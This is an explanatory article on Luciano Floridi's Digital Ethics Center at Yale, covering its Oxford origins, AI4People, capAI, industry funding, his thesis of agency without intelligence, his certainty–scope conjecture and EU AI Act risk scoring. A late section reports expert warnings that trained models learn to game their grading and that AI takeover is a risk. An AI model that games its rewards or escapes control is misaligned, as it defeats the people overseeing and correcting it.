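# The Yale Digital Ethics Center under Luciano Floridi

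## The centre, its people and its Oxford predecessor

The Digital Ethics Center (DEC) is a research unit at Yale University that studies how digital technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect people and societies, and what rules these technologies need. The philosopher Luciano Floridi founded it in 2023 and directs it. The DEC is a separate academic unit within Yale's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and Floridi is a professor in the Cognitive Science Program.

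The centre calls its subject GELSI, short for the governance, ethical, legal and social implications of digital technologies. The term adds governance to ELSI, an acronym genome researchers adopted around 1990. When a hospital buys a diagnostic program, all four kinds of question arise. The ethical question is whether a doctor may defer to the program against her own judgement. The legal question is who pays when it errs, and the social question is which patients end up with worse care. The governance question is who writes and who enforces the rules for such purchases.

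### From announcement to opening

*Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* (2023), a notice on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, made Floridi's appointment public in January 2023. He wanted a place where researchers could work across departments, topics and methods, and expected to start hiring after the summer. But the first advertisement, *Jobs at Yale* (Floridi, 2023), went out to an academic mailing list on 11 April, inviting applications for postdoctoral and postgraduate posts.

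The centre opened that autumn. Tamar Gendler, dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, described it as "an intellectual hub for scholars and practitioners" in the Yale Daily News article *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Floridi had more interventionist aims, and told the student newspaper that the centre could influence legislation, business strategies and university courses. He compared himself to the town's dentist, "telling people to floss and brush before it's too late". The first projects were on the ethics and law of chips for neural interfaces, and on national control of digital infrastructure. The centre does research and also tries to change policy, often in the same publication. It met with state lawmakers in 2025.

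Apart from Floridi, the centre had a research team of five that autumn, with three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants. Renée Sirbu was one of the postgraduate researchers. Jessica Morley, who studies AI in health care, and Claudio Novelli, who works on AI and law, later joined as postdoctoral researchers. Emmie Hine became a research associate while writing a doctorate in law, science and technology at Bologna and KU Leuven, according to Center for AI Policy's *Emmie Hine*. Her work compares the United States, the European Union and China. Syed AbuMusab, a postdoctoral associate, wrote a dissertation on what kind of social thing a chatbot is and now studies Eastern religious and philosophical approaches to aligning AI with human values, according to MINT Lab's *Syed AbuMusab*.

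It is harder to say who remains, because postdoctoral posts are temporary and the profiles of Hine and AbuMusab are undated. The profiles show that each held a post at the centre, but not that either still does. The centre has continued to recruit. Floridi's *Jobs at Yale* (2025) advertised a further round of posts in March 2025, and his *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center* set a deadline of 1 March 2026 for another. Both notices list Joanna Carmona as programme manager. Floridi was still director in September 2026, when ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, interviewed him for *Luciano Floridi*.

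### The Oxford lab

Much of what the centre does began at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the university, launched the Digital Ethics Lab on 17 May 2017 under Floridi's leadership (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017). Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who works on cyber conflict, was its deputy director (Saïd Business School, *Mariarosaria Taddeo*). The lab's remit included algorithms, e-health, cyber conflict and virtual reality. Floridi and Taddeo were series editors of its yearbook, and Öhman and Watson collected the lab's research from that period in *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*.

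The lab's papers typically broke a loose ideal into conditions that a project could meet or fail. In *How to Design AI for Social Good*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) reviewed 27 projects that used AI on social problems, identified seven ethical factors from them, and recommended a practice for each.

The best-known work of those years came out of a wider collaboration. AI4People was an initiative of Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy, and Floridi chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts. The committee's report, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, started from six existing statements of AI principles, among them the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a list from a House of Lords committee. Together the six contained 47 principles. The committee compared these with the four principles that medical ethicists commonly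 use, found that the four covered most of the ground, and added a fifth:

- Beneficence: AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet.
- Non-maleficence: it should do no harm, which includes protecting privacy and security.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide which decisions they hand over.
- Justice: the benefits should reach everyone, and AI should not entrench discrimination.
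- Explicability: people should be able to understand how a system works and to hold someone accountable for it.

The paper then made 20 recommendations to policymakers and others. It also treated underuse of AI as a problem in its own right, and listed "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" among the possible causes.

The comparison shows that six groups of drafters, all with a base in Europe or North America and writing within about fifteen months of one another, wanted similar things. Their agreement is useful to know about, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do when two principles conflict. The framework still had a large effect. *An absurdist ethics of AI*, a later philosophical article, credits Floridi's work with practically defining the debate on AI ethics, especially in Europe. Floridi also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose guidelines he calls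 the ethical frame of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that sets duties according to risk. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), however, the Commission's 2021 proposal took up only five of the group's seven requirements and left out environmental and social well-being as too vague for a legal act.

By then Floridi and his co-authors had turned to auditing. The proposed Act required a *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements before it goes on the market. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente, Floridi and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the plan's concepts were too vague to verify and that its safeguards were weak where a company checked itself.

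*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) addressed the first weakness with a procedure for checking an AI system at each stage of its life, from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. A company that follows the procedure produces three documents. The internal review protocol records what the company did to prevent and correct failures, and stays confidential unless a contract or court case calls for it. A summary datasheet goes to the EU's public database of high-risk systems. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers.

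At the launch, co-author Matthias Holweg of Oxford's Saïd Business School said the team had first built the most comprehensive database of AI failures to date (Floridi, Taddeo and Mökander, 2022, *Academics launch new report to help protect society from unethical AI*). The checks target failures that recur in the database, which is a sensible way to write a checklist. But *capAI* also states that an auditable, standard process can avoid the most common failures. A catalogue of past failures cannot establish that; it would require comparing companies that use the procedure with companies that don't. *capAI* also does little about the second weakness, since the company still conducts the review and keeps the fullest record of it to itself.

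The final law made self-assessment the normal route. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses go through internal control, and only the biometric systems on that list need an outside assessor. AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, also needs one. The need that capAI addressed is therefore real. Its authors promised regular updates as the law changed, but the last revision on record dates from July 2022, two years before the Act became law, so a company using it today would have to check every step against the final text.

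### What moved to Yale

Sources disagree on when the Oxford lab ended. Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* dates his directorship from May 2017 to June 2021, while Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) still called him its director in June 2023. The earlier date seems more likely because it comes from the department that housed the lab, and because the March 2022 launch notice for capAI credits the business school, the Oxford Internet Institute and a centre in Bologna but doesn't mention the lab. capAI is therefore the work of people from the lab, but probably wasn't an official lab project.

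Taddeo stayed in Oxford and kept the work on national defence and cyber conflict. She became a full professor in September 2023, just as Floridi was starting at Yale, and leads a group on digital ethics and defence technologies, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. She and Floridi still collaborate, and edited *A Companion to Digital Ethics* together in 2025. Taddeo has also edited the journal *Minds and Machines* since 2016. Floridi has been editor-in-chief of *Philosophy & Technology* since it started in 2010, so he influences what the field publishes as well as what the centre writes. He still held that post in 2025, according to Dartmouth's *Luciano Floridi*.

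The Yale centre's mission is almost word for word that of the Oxford lab. In 2017 the lab set out to "identify the benefits and enhance the positive opportunities" of digital innovation and to mitigate "its risks and shortcomings". In 2023 the centre's stated aim was to "identify and enhance the benefits" and mitigate the "risks and shortcomings". The main idea about AI carried over too. *AI4People* called AI a reservoir of "smart agency", and *capAI* called it a resource of agency for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Both descriptions are early versions of Floridi's present thesis, agency without intelligence, which holds that AI systems act effectively without understanding anything.

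Among the Yale staff, Morley had already written with Floridi at Oxford and Hine has an Oxford degree, but most of the Oxford lab's other leading authors did not become part of the core staff at Yale. The centre looks more like the next stage of Floridi's own research programme than a continuation of the lab.

Floridi also holds a chair in the sociology of culture and communication at the University of Bologna, which he kept when he left Oxford. His post is in the Department of Legal Studies, which helps to explain why a philosopher's centre in Connecticut publishes so much on European law. Bologna's Centre for Digital Ethics co-produced capAI, and Hine's doctorate shows that young researchers can belong to both Bologna and Yale.

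### Teaching, method and a chatbot

The centre has taught through weekly workshops since its first autumn, when it ran them with Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* describes the series of ten that began in September 2024. The 75-minute sessions were open to anyone at Yale and covered topics including the nature of AI, digital sovereignty and the environment. Floridi hoped participants would leave believing that they were living through a revolution and wanting to help steer it.

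The first session introduced *levels of abstraction*, the method behind much of his philosophy. A level of abstraction is the set of features, or "observables", that someone decides to record about a system, each with a stated meaning and a range of possible values. For example, an engineer studying a program that decides on bank loans might record only its running time and how often it predicts defaults correctly. At that level, the engineer can't tell whether the program treats women fairly, because the description does not include sex. If the engineer also records each applicant's sex and the program's decision, they can at least count how many women and men the program refuses.

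Floridi's rule is to state the level of abstraction, and the purpose for choosing it, before arguing. This reveals when two sides are describing different things. It helps less when they disagree about which features matter, because the choice of observables often partly decides the argument. This limitation matters wherever the method supports a large conclusion about what AI is.

In 2024 Nicolas Gertler, a first-year Yale student and research assistant at the centre, and Rithvik Sabnekar, a high-school student in Texas, built LuFlot (the Luciano Floridi Bot), a chatbot based on the writings of the centre's director. Floridi explains in *LuFlot* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with *retrieval-augmented generation*: the software searches his writings for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which composes an answer with citations. Readers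 need to check answers against the citations because the bot can invent things. When a journalist friend of Floridi's asked about himself, it made up an article that the two had supposedly written together. Coffey (2024), in *Yale freshman creates AI chatbot with answers on AI ethics*, reported that LuFlot received 11,000 queries from more than 85 countries in its first two weeks, which shows interest in the bot but not whether people learned from it.

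### Company money

Neither the hiring notices nor the student newspaper's reports name a funder for the Yale centre. The record of company funding is from Floridi's years at Oxford, where it is substantial. His Oxford profile lists Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the supporters of his research over five years, along with public bodies such as the European Commission. *How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) also lists DeepMind, Google's AI company, as a supporter. EUobserver reported that Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab itself.

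Among companies, Floridi was most closely connected to Google. He sat on its advisory board on the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people have some search results about themselves removed. In 2019, while also advising the European Commission, he joined Google's new council on responsible AI, which the company dissolved about a week after announcing it. The council seat was unpaid, according to his Oxford profile.

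Critics object to this kind of arrangement on principle. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, quoted in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019), argues that a university abandons its central role when it takes a firm's money to study the moral and legal implications of that firm's core business. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served with Floridi on the EU expert group, called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies pay for debate to put off regulation, in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Floridi recognises the danger. *capAI* calls the use of ethics to delay or avoid good legislation "ethics lobbying".

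Floridi has replied that he does all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Victoria Nash, who directed the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar defence and added that many of its faculty and students were among the strongest critics of technology firms. Both replies address the suspicion that funders influence conclusions, and none of these investigations found a case of a company dictating a conclusion to Floridi.

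They do not deal with a subtler version of the objection. Mohamed Abdalla, whose paper *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the research funding of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money can have an influence without changing anyone's mind. Academics hostile to the companies are less likely to apply for their grants, so friendlier views end up over-represented in universities and in policymaking, even if every scholar is sincere. *AI4People* shows why this is hard to rule out. People from IBM Research, the South Korean internet company Naver and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, co-wrote it with others, and *AI4People* warned against heavy-handed regulation. The warning may be sound, but a committee with no industry members might have given it less room.

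## Philosophical arguments about what AI is and what to fear from it

Floridi's thesis of agency without intelligence implies that "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name for the technology. Domus' *Artificial Intelligence is a marriage between men and machines* reports that he was already describing AI as a divorce in 2018, while he still ran the Oxford lab. He states the thesis most fully in his book *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference", 2025), which won an Italian prize for international non-fiction and came out in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* (Floridi, 2026).

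### Acting without understanding

Floridi uses "agency" in a sense that does not require intentions. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for counting an artificial system as an agent, which *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) summarises. The system and its surroundings must affect each other, it must run without direct outside control, and it must change its behaviour in response to past interactions. A spam filter meets all three without understanding the messages it handles. It reads and moves mail, runs without anyone directing it, and sorts differently after users correct it.

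The list doesn't include goals, but *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* adds them as a further condition, since people usually build such systems to achieve something. However, the abstract of Floridi's Moritz College of Law lecture to lawyers, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, denies that AI systems have any intention at all. This matters when judging the danger, because the usual fear is of a system that pursues the wrong goal.

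The argument for "without intelligence" begins with the old assumption that any agent that acts well and on purpose, even a sheepdog rounding up sheep, must understand the point of the action. Floridi told ISSNAF that AI has broken this link between action and understanding. His phone, he said, plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot.

Floridi gave two analogies in a 2025 conversation with Public Seminar. A visitor who finds clean dishes in his kitchen can't tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them, because quite different processes can produce the same result. In the second analogy, a machine assembles a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens* on a transparent screen. A person watching from the front sees philosophers and sky appear and concludes that the machine knows what it is depicting. But every piece is white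 on the machine's side, and the machine only matches shapes. He thinks language models handle words in the same way, working on syntax (the patterns in which symbols combine) and never reaching semantics (what the symbols mean).

The dishes analogy shows that a good result doesn't prove understanding, but a good result doesn't disprove it either. The argument depends mainly on the jigsaw, which assumes its conclusion by making the pieces blank. The jigsaw builds on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment that Floridi says still holds. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and produces replies that Chinese readers find fluent. A common objection is that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. The jigsaw doesn't answer this objection, because it describes the process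 at one level of abstraction and meaning might appear at another.

Floridi also sets a high bar for understanding. He grants dogs, birds and dolphins some semantics, but he defines the full human kind as using language to interpret the world and to think beyond the here and now. When his interviewers asked whether this notion of intelligence reflects a Western bias, he replied that he had counted more than twenty definitions of intelligence, and that the sense-making he has in mind belongs to every human culture. That is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it also means that a creature without understanding in his strong sense can still be clever or dangerous.

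### Rebuilding the world for machines

Floridi argues that machines can succeed without understanding anything because people rearrange the surroundings to suit them, which he calls *enveloping*. The term comes from robotics, where engineers arrange a space around a robot so that it works better. A dishwasher, for example, succeeds because it washes inside a closed box with racks and jets rather than at a sink. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a set of essays on his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea to a whole society that keeps its records, streets and shops in digital form.

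Two distinctions from the book explain which tasks can be treated this way. The first is between *difficult* tasks, which take skill, as ironing a shirt does, and *complex* tasks, which take many computational steps. Machines are good at complex tasks, so designers try to turn difficult tasks into complex ones, even if the number of steps grows enormously. The second distinction is between constitutive rules, like those of chess, which create every legal move, and constraining rules, like those of football, which limit people who could kick a ball anyway. A program can generate all its training data for chess by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Floridi predicts that AI will be the best player wherever people can turn an activity into a game with constitutive rules.

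This explains AlphaZero better than it explains a chatbot. People wrote ordinary prose for one another, and language models learned to handle it without anyone rewriting it to suit machines. Floridi could reply that putting the world's text online was the enveloping. But then the envelope includes almost everything people write down, and we can no longer use the idea to predict much about where machines will fail.

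None of the Syndicate essays disputes that AI lacks intelligence. Ugo Pagallo objects that Floridi overlooks soft law, the guidelines and recommendations that authorities issue to complement legislation, and Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge ask how ethics relates to fundamental rights in AI regulation. Two essays discuss enveloping and its effects on people. Massimo Durante, a legal philosopher, asks what happens to politics when rulers can treat society as a space of prediction and calculation. In his reply, Floridi concedes that citizens may be subject to constitutive rules that they can't see and never agreed to, which he calls a "democratic deficit of intelligibility". He also concedes that software could blur the line between lawmakers, governments and courts if it both makes and enforces rules. But he hopes that the same systems could make complicated issues easier for voters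 to follow.

Alessandro Blasimme takes up a question that Floridi raises in the book, whether people are the purpose of enveloping (fitting the world to AI) or one of its materials. He adds that readers get the impression that nobody can stop the process or seriously interfere with it. Floridi agrees that the question is the right one. His answer on stopping is "better enveloping", which need not mean less of it. He told ISSNAF that enveloping "is a choice, and it is ours", yet he wrote to Durante that the issue is not whether it will happen but how people manage it. In Fontevecchia's interview *No debemos intentar frenar la IA* (2026), he likewise advised adding AI intelligently and critically instead of trying to slow it. If enveloping is a choice, people should also be able to refuse some of it, and Blasimme's objection stands until Floridi explains when they can.

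### What the mathematics of 2026 does to the thesis

Floridi (2023) wrote in an essay that large language models neither reason nor understand, and are not a step towards the AI of science fiction. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the field's two big open problems. One solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepted the proof.

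Floridi could reply that in his interview with ISSNAF two months earlier, he had already listed advanced mathematics among the things that systems do "without understanding anything whatsoever". Formal mathematics also fits his account of enveloping very well, because its rules are constitutive, like those of chess, and a machine can test its own moves.

But the rules only determine which steps are legal, not which of the countless legal steps are useful, and choosing well among them is much of what teachers mean when they say that a student understands a subject. The claim that models don't reason now looks wrong, because a system that finds a long valid argument to a new conclusion is reasoning in any sense that matters in practice. The claim that they don't understand can still be defended. But if no achievement would count as evidence of understanding, the dispute is about the definition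 of the word or what happens inside the models, rather than what machines can do, and analogies with kitchens can't settle it.

Floridi argues that a system without understanding can't answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it. The conclusion is sensible, but it depends less on the system's lack of understanding than he suggests. It would still hold if the system understood everything, since employers often have to answer for employees who understand their work. The hard part is deciding which of the designers, buyers and users must answer, and Floridi admits that this can be difficult.

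### The certainty–scope conjecture

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, tried to put a limit on AI into mathematics. The intuition is old. A pocket calculator never errs but only does sums, whereas a language model takes on anything and sometimes gets it wrong. He conjectures that no system can escape this trade-off, and defines two quantities for a system M:

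- Certainty, C(M), is one minus the worst-case error probability. If M errs 2% of the time on its hardest input, and less on every other, C(M) is 0.98.
- Scope, S(M) = K(I) + K(O), adds the description lengths of the set of possible inputs, I, and of possible outputs, O. K is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses need about a million bits.

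The conjecture is that C(M) · S(M) ≤ k for every "sufficiently expressive" system, where C(M) is the system's certainty, S(M) is its scope, and k is the same positive constant for all such systems. If this holds, a system whose scope exceeds k cannot reach perfect certainty, C(M) = 1, so some error remains however much its makers train it.

Floridi cites four bodies of research in support. Each is sound, but they concern different trade-offs, and none implies the one he proposes. Work on knowledge representation found that richer logical languages make reasoning slower or impossible to complete, which limits computation rather than accuracy. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats all others across all possible tasks, but real tasks are a small, orderly subset of these. Results on formal verification, such as Rice's theorem, rule out a general procedure for verifying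 every program, though engineers can still prove particular programs correct. Finally, the theory of probably approximately correct learning shows that broader learners need more examples. Those examples reduce the error, so breadth does not impose a fixed minimum error.

The formula fails when one puts numbers in. Floridi states in a footnote that k is strictly less than 1, so a system with perfect certainty would need a scope of less than one bit, which is effectively none. Yet his example of certainty is Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, in which people write proofs that a computer can check. Suppose that describing Coq's inputs and outputs takes 10,000 bits. With certainty at 1, the product of certainty and scope is 10,000, more than ten thousand times the permitted maximum. The words "sufficiently expressive" are meant to exempt trivial devices, and Coq is not trivial.

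For broad systems, the inequality is either far too strict or trivially true. If k is 0.9 and a system's scope is 1,000 bits, its certainty can be at most 0.0009, so it must fail at least 99.91% of the time on some input. That is a much stronger claim than that broad systems sometimes err. But if a language model always fails on a single input, its certainty is zero. The product of certainty and scope is then also zero, so the inequality holds whatever the scope, even if the model answers every other question perfectly.

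The measure of scope is also flawed, because description length does not measure breadth. A very short program can list every string of up to a million characters, so the set of all such texts scores low on scope. A list of 1,000 randomly chosen 64-bit numbers is tiny by comparison, but describing it almost certainly takes more than 50,000 bits. Making k larger would resolve the problem with Coq but not this one. It is also unclear what counts as an error in much of what generative AI produces, since a request for a sonnet, for example, has no single correct answer.

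Some of these difficulties may come from revision. Floridi credits Alberto Messina with finding mistakes in the formula in an earlier version, and Claudio Novelli, of the Yale centre, with noticing that a graph was wrong. Messina also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon's measure of information, which is easier to compute. Floridi agreed that this would be better but left the change for Messina to publish.

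Immediato (2025), in *Epistemic Trade-Off*, quotes the inequality in a different form, 1 − C(M) · S(M) ≥ k. Under the usual order of operations, this still keeps C(M) · S(M) below 1. If 1 − C(M) should be in brackets, the inequality means that error times scope never falls below k, so even a pocket calculator must sometimes be wrong.

Generoso Immediato, who has worked on autonomous transport, likes the intuition but objects that nobody can use the formula. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so a safety engineer can't work out a system's scope or audit someone else's figure. He also objects that Floridi treats an AI system as self-contained. A driverless train's reliability depends on its operators, track and maintenance, and changes over time. Both points are good, and the second would hold even with a better formula. But Immediato goes too far in claiming that nobody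 could prove or disprove the conjecture. Refuting it only requires showing that Coq's scope is at least one bit, not calculating it exactly.

Floridi accepts that his conjecture might turn out to be provable, false or just a pattern that holds in practice, and if forced to guess he would choose "empirical regularity". As a rule of thumb, though, he is right that the wider the range of situations a system faces, the harder it is to guarantee what it will do.

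Floridi advises regulators not to demand perfect safety from a driverless car on open roads, and says anyone who does should have to show that it is possible. Regulators should instead require that developers can measure and manage the risk, with fallback systems, insurance and regular audits in place. Most safety engineers would agree, and the AI Act already sets duties by degree of risk. Floridi also suggests that evaluators report two numbers for each system: how many situations it covers and how confident one can be in its answers.

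### A broad generator with a strict checker

Floridi's remedy for the trade-off is to combine systems. A car might use a neural network to interpret camera images and a formally verified controller to brake. A clearer example is using AI to write proofs and Lean to check them. The AI can try almost any idea and will often be wrong, but Lean rejects every proof with a faulty step. Together they can cover most of mathematics and still release only valid proofs.

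Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as an error. If the pair may answer "no proof found", it never gives a wrong answer, so C = 1 with a scope far above one bit. If it must settle every question, each failure to find a proof is an error and C falls to 0. Neither figure is informative, since a program that always declined to answer would also have perfect certainty. Floridi's two numbers, confidence and coverage, describe the situation much better. Confidence is nearly total, and coverage is the share of problems for which the pair finds a proof. AI raised that share in 2026 without lowering confidence, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between the two.

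The arrangement works because Lean can check the whole answer. In a car, a verified braking controller still depends on a neural network to interpret the camera images. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the controller won't brake, even though it is working as designed. Most of the uses that worry regulators, such as diagnosis or hiring, have the same limitation. Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked means what mathematicians intended.

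### Apocalypse and the "real" worries

In interviews in late 2026, Floridi scorns the idea that AI might destroy or overthrow humanity. He calls it the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed in an interview by Patricia Fernández de Lis, which Instituto Humanitas Unisinos republished on 3 December as *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026). He does allow for a "good fear" of an extremely powerful tool. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa* (2026), from November, he lists the real fears as who controls what, data, and the environmental impact.

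Floridi had explained the worry about control to Public Seminar. He said a handful of companies hold both the data and the AI built from it, answer only to markets, and face too little competition to care about much besides profit. He expects the result to resemble *Brave New World* more than *1984*, with companies telling contented consumers what to watch, buy and like. He named Google and Microsoft among these companies, though both had funded his research.

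Floridi is also sceptical about a "jobs apocalypse". He gave ISSNAF the example of Amazon, which cut about 30,000 corporate jobs and at first attributed the cuts mainly to AI, but later said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of them. The cuts were roughly 10% of its office staff and under 2% of its whole workforce, and he said that the figure a writer chooses usually shows what the writer wants to prove. He expects AI to change the kind of work people do more than the amount.

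Others who know the technology well are far more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported the reasoning that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and Christiano's three-year estimate may prove wrong. But they deserve an answer on the merits, because propaganda and greed can explain why a claim spreads without showing whether it is true.

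In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi argues that successful agency without intelligence does not lead to the Singularity, the imagined point at which machines improve themselves beyond human reach. He told ISSNAF that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both mistakenly see AI as an intelligence on its way to overtaking people.

The dismissal doesn't follow from the thesis, because something that understands nothing can still kill millions, as a virus can. Christiano's worry doesn't require understanding in Floridi's strong sense. It requires only a system that training has made good at getting high scores, and that keeps getting them when the scores diverge from human interests. Floridi's thesis even removes one source of comfort, because if machines can do tasks that until recently needed a mind, those tasks may include planning, persuading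 people and breaking into computers. According to Domus, Floridi said in 2018 that he would sleep soundly if machines were intelligent, and that most of the problems arise because they are not and yet act for us, and better than us.

Floridi could still make two other arguments. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, accountability and data governance, which the EU expert group he sat on spent its time on. This is a reason to keep working on those problems, but it supports ignoring a catastrophe only if the catastrophe is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. The second argument, based on enveloping, is better. If machines succeed only in surroundings that people have prepared for them, they should fail elsewhere. How much protection that gives depends on how much of the world has not been prepared in this way, and Floridi himself says the prepared part keeps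 growing.

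## Legal analysis and advice to lawmakers

Floridi advises regulators to manage the risks of AI instead of demanding perfect safety. This advice doesn't settle how much regulation a given level of risk justifies, and several of the centre's legal papers address such questions. Legal analysis works well for finding gaps and conflicts in a statute and for designing procedures that fit existing law, but determining whether a rule makes anyone safer requires evidence from places where it is in force.

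### Scoring risk by scenario

The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans those with unacceptable risk and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be identified as AI, and minimal-risk systems are covered only by voluntary codes. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) objected that the level depends mostly on the area of use, such as hiring or border control, and too little on who might be hurt and how. They try to work out how strict the rules for a system should be, whereas *capAI* gave companies a procedure for checking one.

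Floridi was the only one of the five authors then at Yale, and he also listed Bologna. Novelli, Federico Casolari and Antonino Rotolo were at Bologna, and Taddeo was in Oxford. An earlier version, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Floridi at Bologna and Oxford, so the work began before he moved to Yale.

The method borrows its parts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and later climate research. Risk has four determinants, which the paper illustrates with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

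- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as outdated training data or a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Exposure covers what could suffer. Here that means defendants, and also values such as equality and the right to a defence.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes the harm more likely or worse, such as poverty, or judges who don't understand the software's limits.
- Response means protections that already exist, for example a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

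Each determinant has several *drivers*, which can add up, reinforce one another or trigger one another. For example, biased data does more damage in an opaque system because people can't spot the bias and correct it. The assessor also considers risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability law, and risks that regulation creates, such as losing the benefits of a banned tool.

The assessor uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, then looks up the risk category in a grid. A major harm counts as unacceptable if its likelihood is above 40%, high-risk between 20% and 40%, and limited-risk below 20%. A system with a 15% chance of doing major harm would therefore face little more than a duty of transparency, which seems far too lenient. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that other people might fill in the grid differently.

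The second stage tests whether the category is proportionate, using a simplified formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I measures how far the rules for a category interfere with the value that the system serves, which is public safety in the example. A ban scores 16, high-risk rules 4, limited-risk rules 2 and minimal-risk rules 1. C measures how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, which is the principle that punishment depends on personal guilt. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. C and both weights use the same scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16.

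Novelli and colleagues accept any result from 1 to 4. The range reflects a principle of British safety law, under which people must keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. A result above 4 suggests the rules are too strict, and a result below 1 suggests they are too lenient.

For the reoffending software, the paper assumes that the first stage has produced the category "unacceptable". I is then 16 and the other three values are 4, so W = 64/16 = 4, and the ban just passes. (The paper calls the category "high-risk" at this point, but 16 is its score for a ban.) The paper stops there. Keeping the other values and changing only the category gives these results:

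| Category | I | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 16 | 4 | Passes |
| High | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 | Too soft |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 | Too soft |

Banning the software and allowing it under strict duties both pass the test, so it doesn't settle the choice that lawmakers care about most. The results are also very sensitive to the weights the assessor chooses. If the assessor lowers the weight of the guilt principle from 4 to 2, every result doubles. The ban then fails with a result of 8, while high-risk and even limited-risk rules pass.

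The paper acknowledges that nobody can fix the numerical value of a fundamental right in advance, and it uses numbers partly for clarity. A numerical score also gives a court or critic a specific judgement to challenge. But the example never shows how to get from the four determinants to a likelihood or a severity, so two careful assessors could describe the same scenario identically and still rate it differently.

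Novelli and colleagues propose three uses for the method. Regulators could apply all four categories to each listed use of AI, companies could contest a high-risk label, and companies could organise their internal risk management around it. They consider the first use the least practical, partly because it would shift power from EU institutions to national authorities. They also acknowledge that the extra work might initially deter companies from using AI, and suggest that the EU list the main drivers for each area in advance.

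The paper was based on drafts of the Act, and the final text left less room for its method. Lawmakers kept the list of high-risk uses. Under Article 6, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company that supplies the system makes this assessment, whereas in the paper the organisation using it does. For crime prediction, the paper's example, the Act bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats most other software for predicting reoffending as high-risk. Lawmakers thus classified these systems by what the prediction is based on, which is not a factor in the paper's formula.

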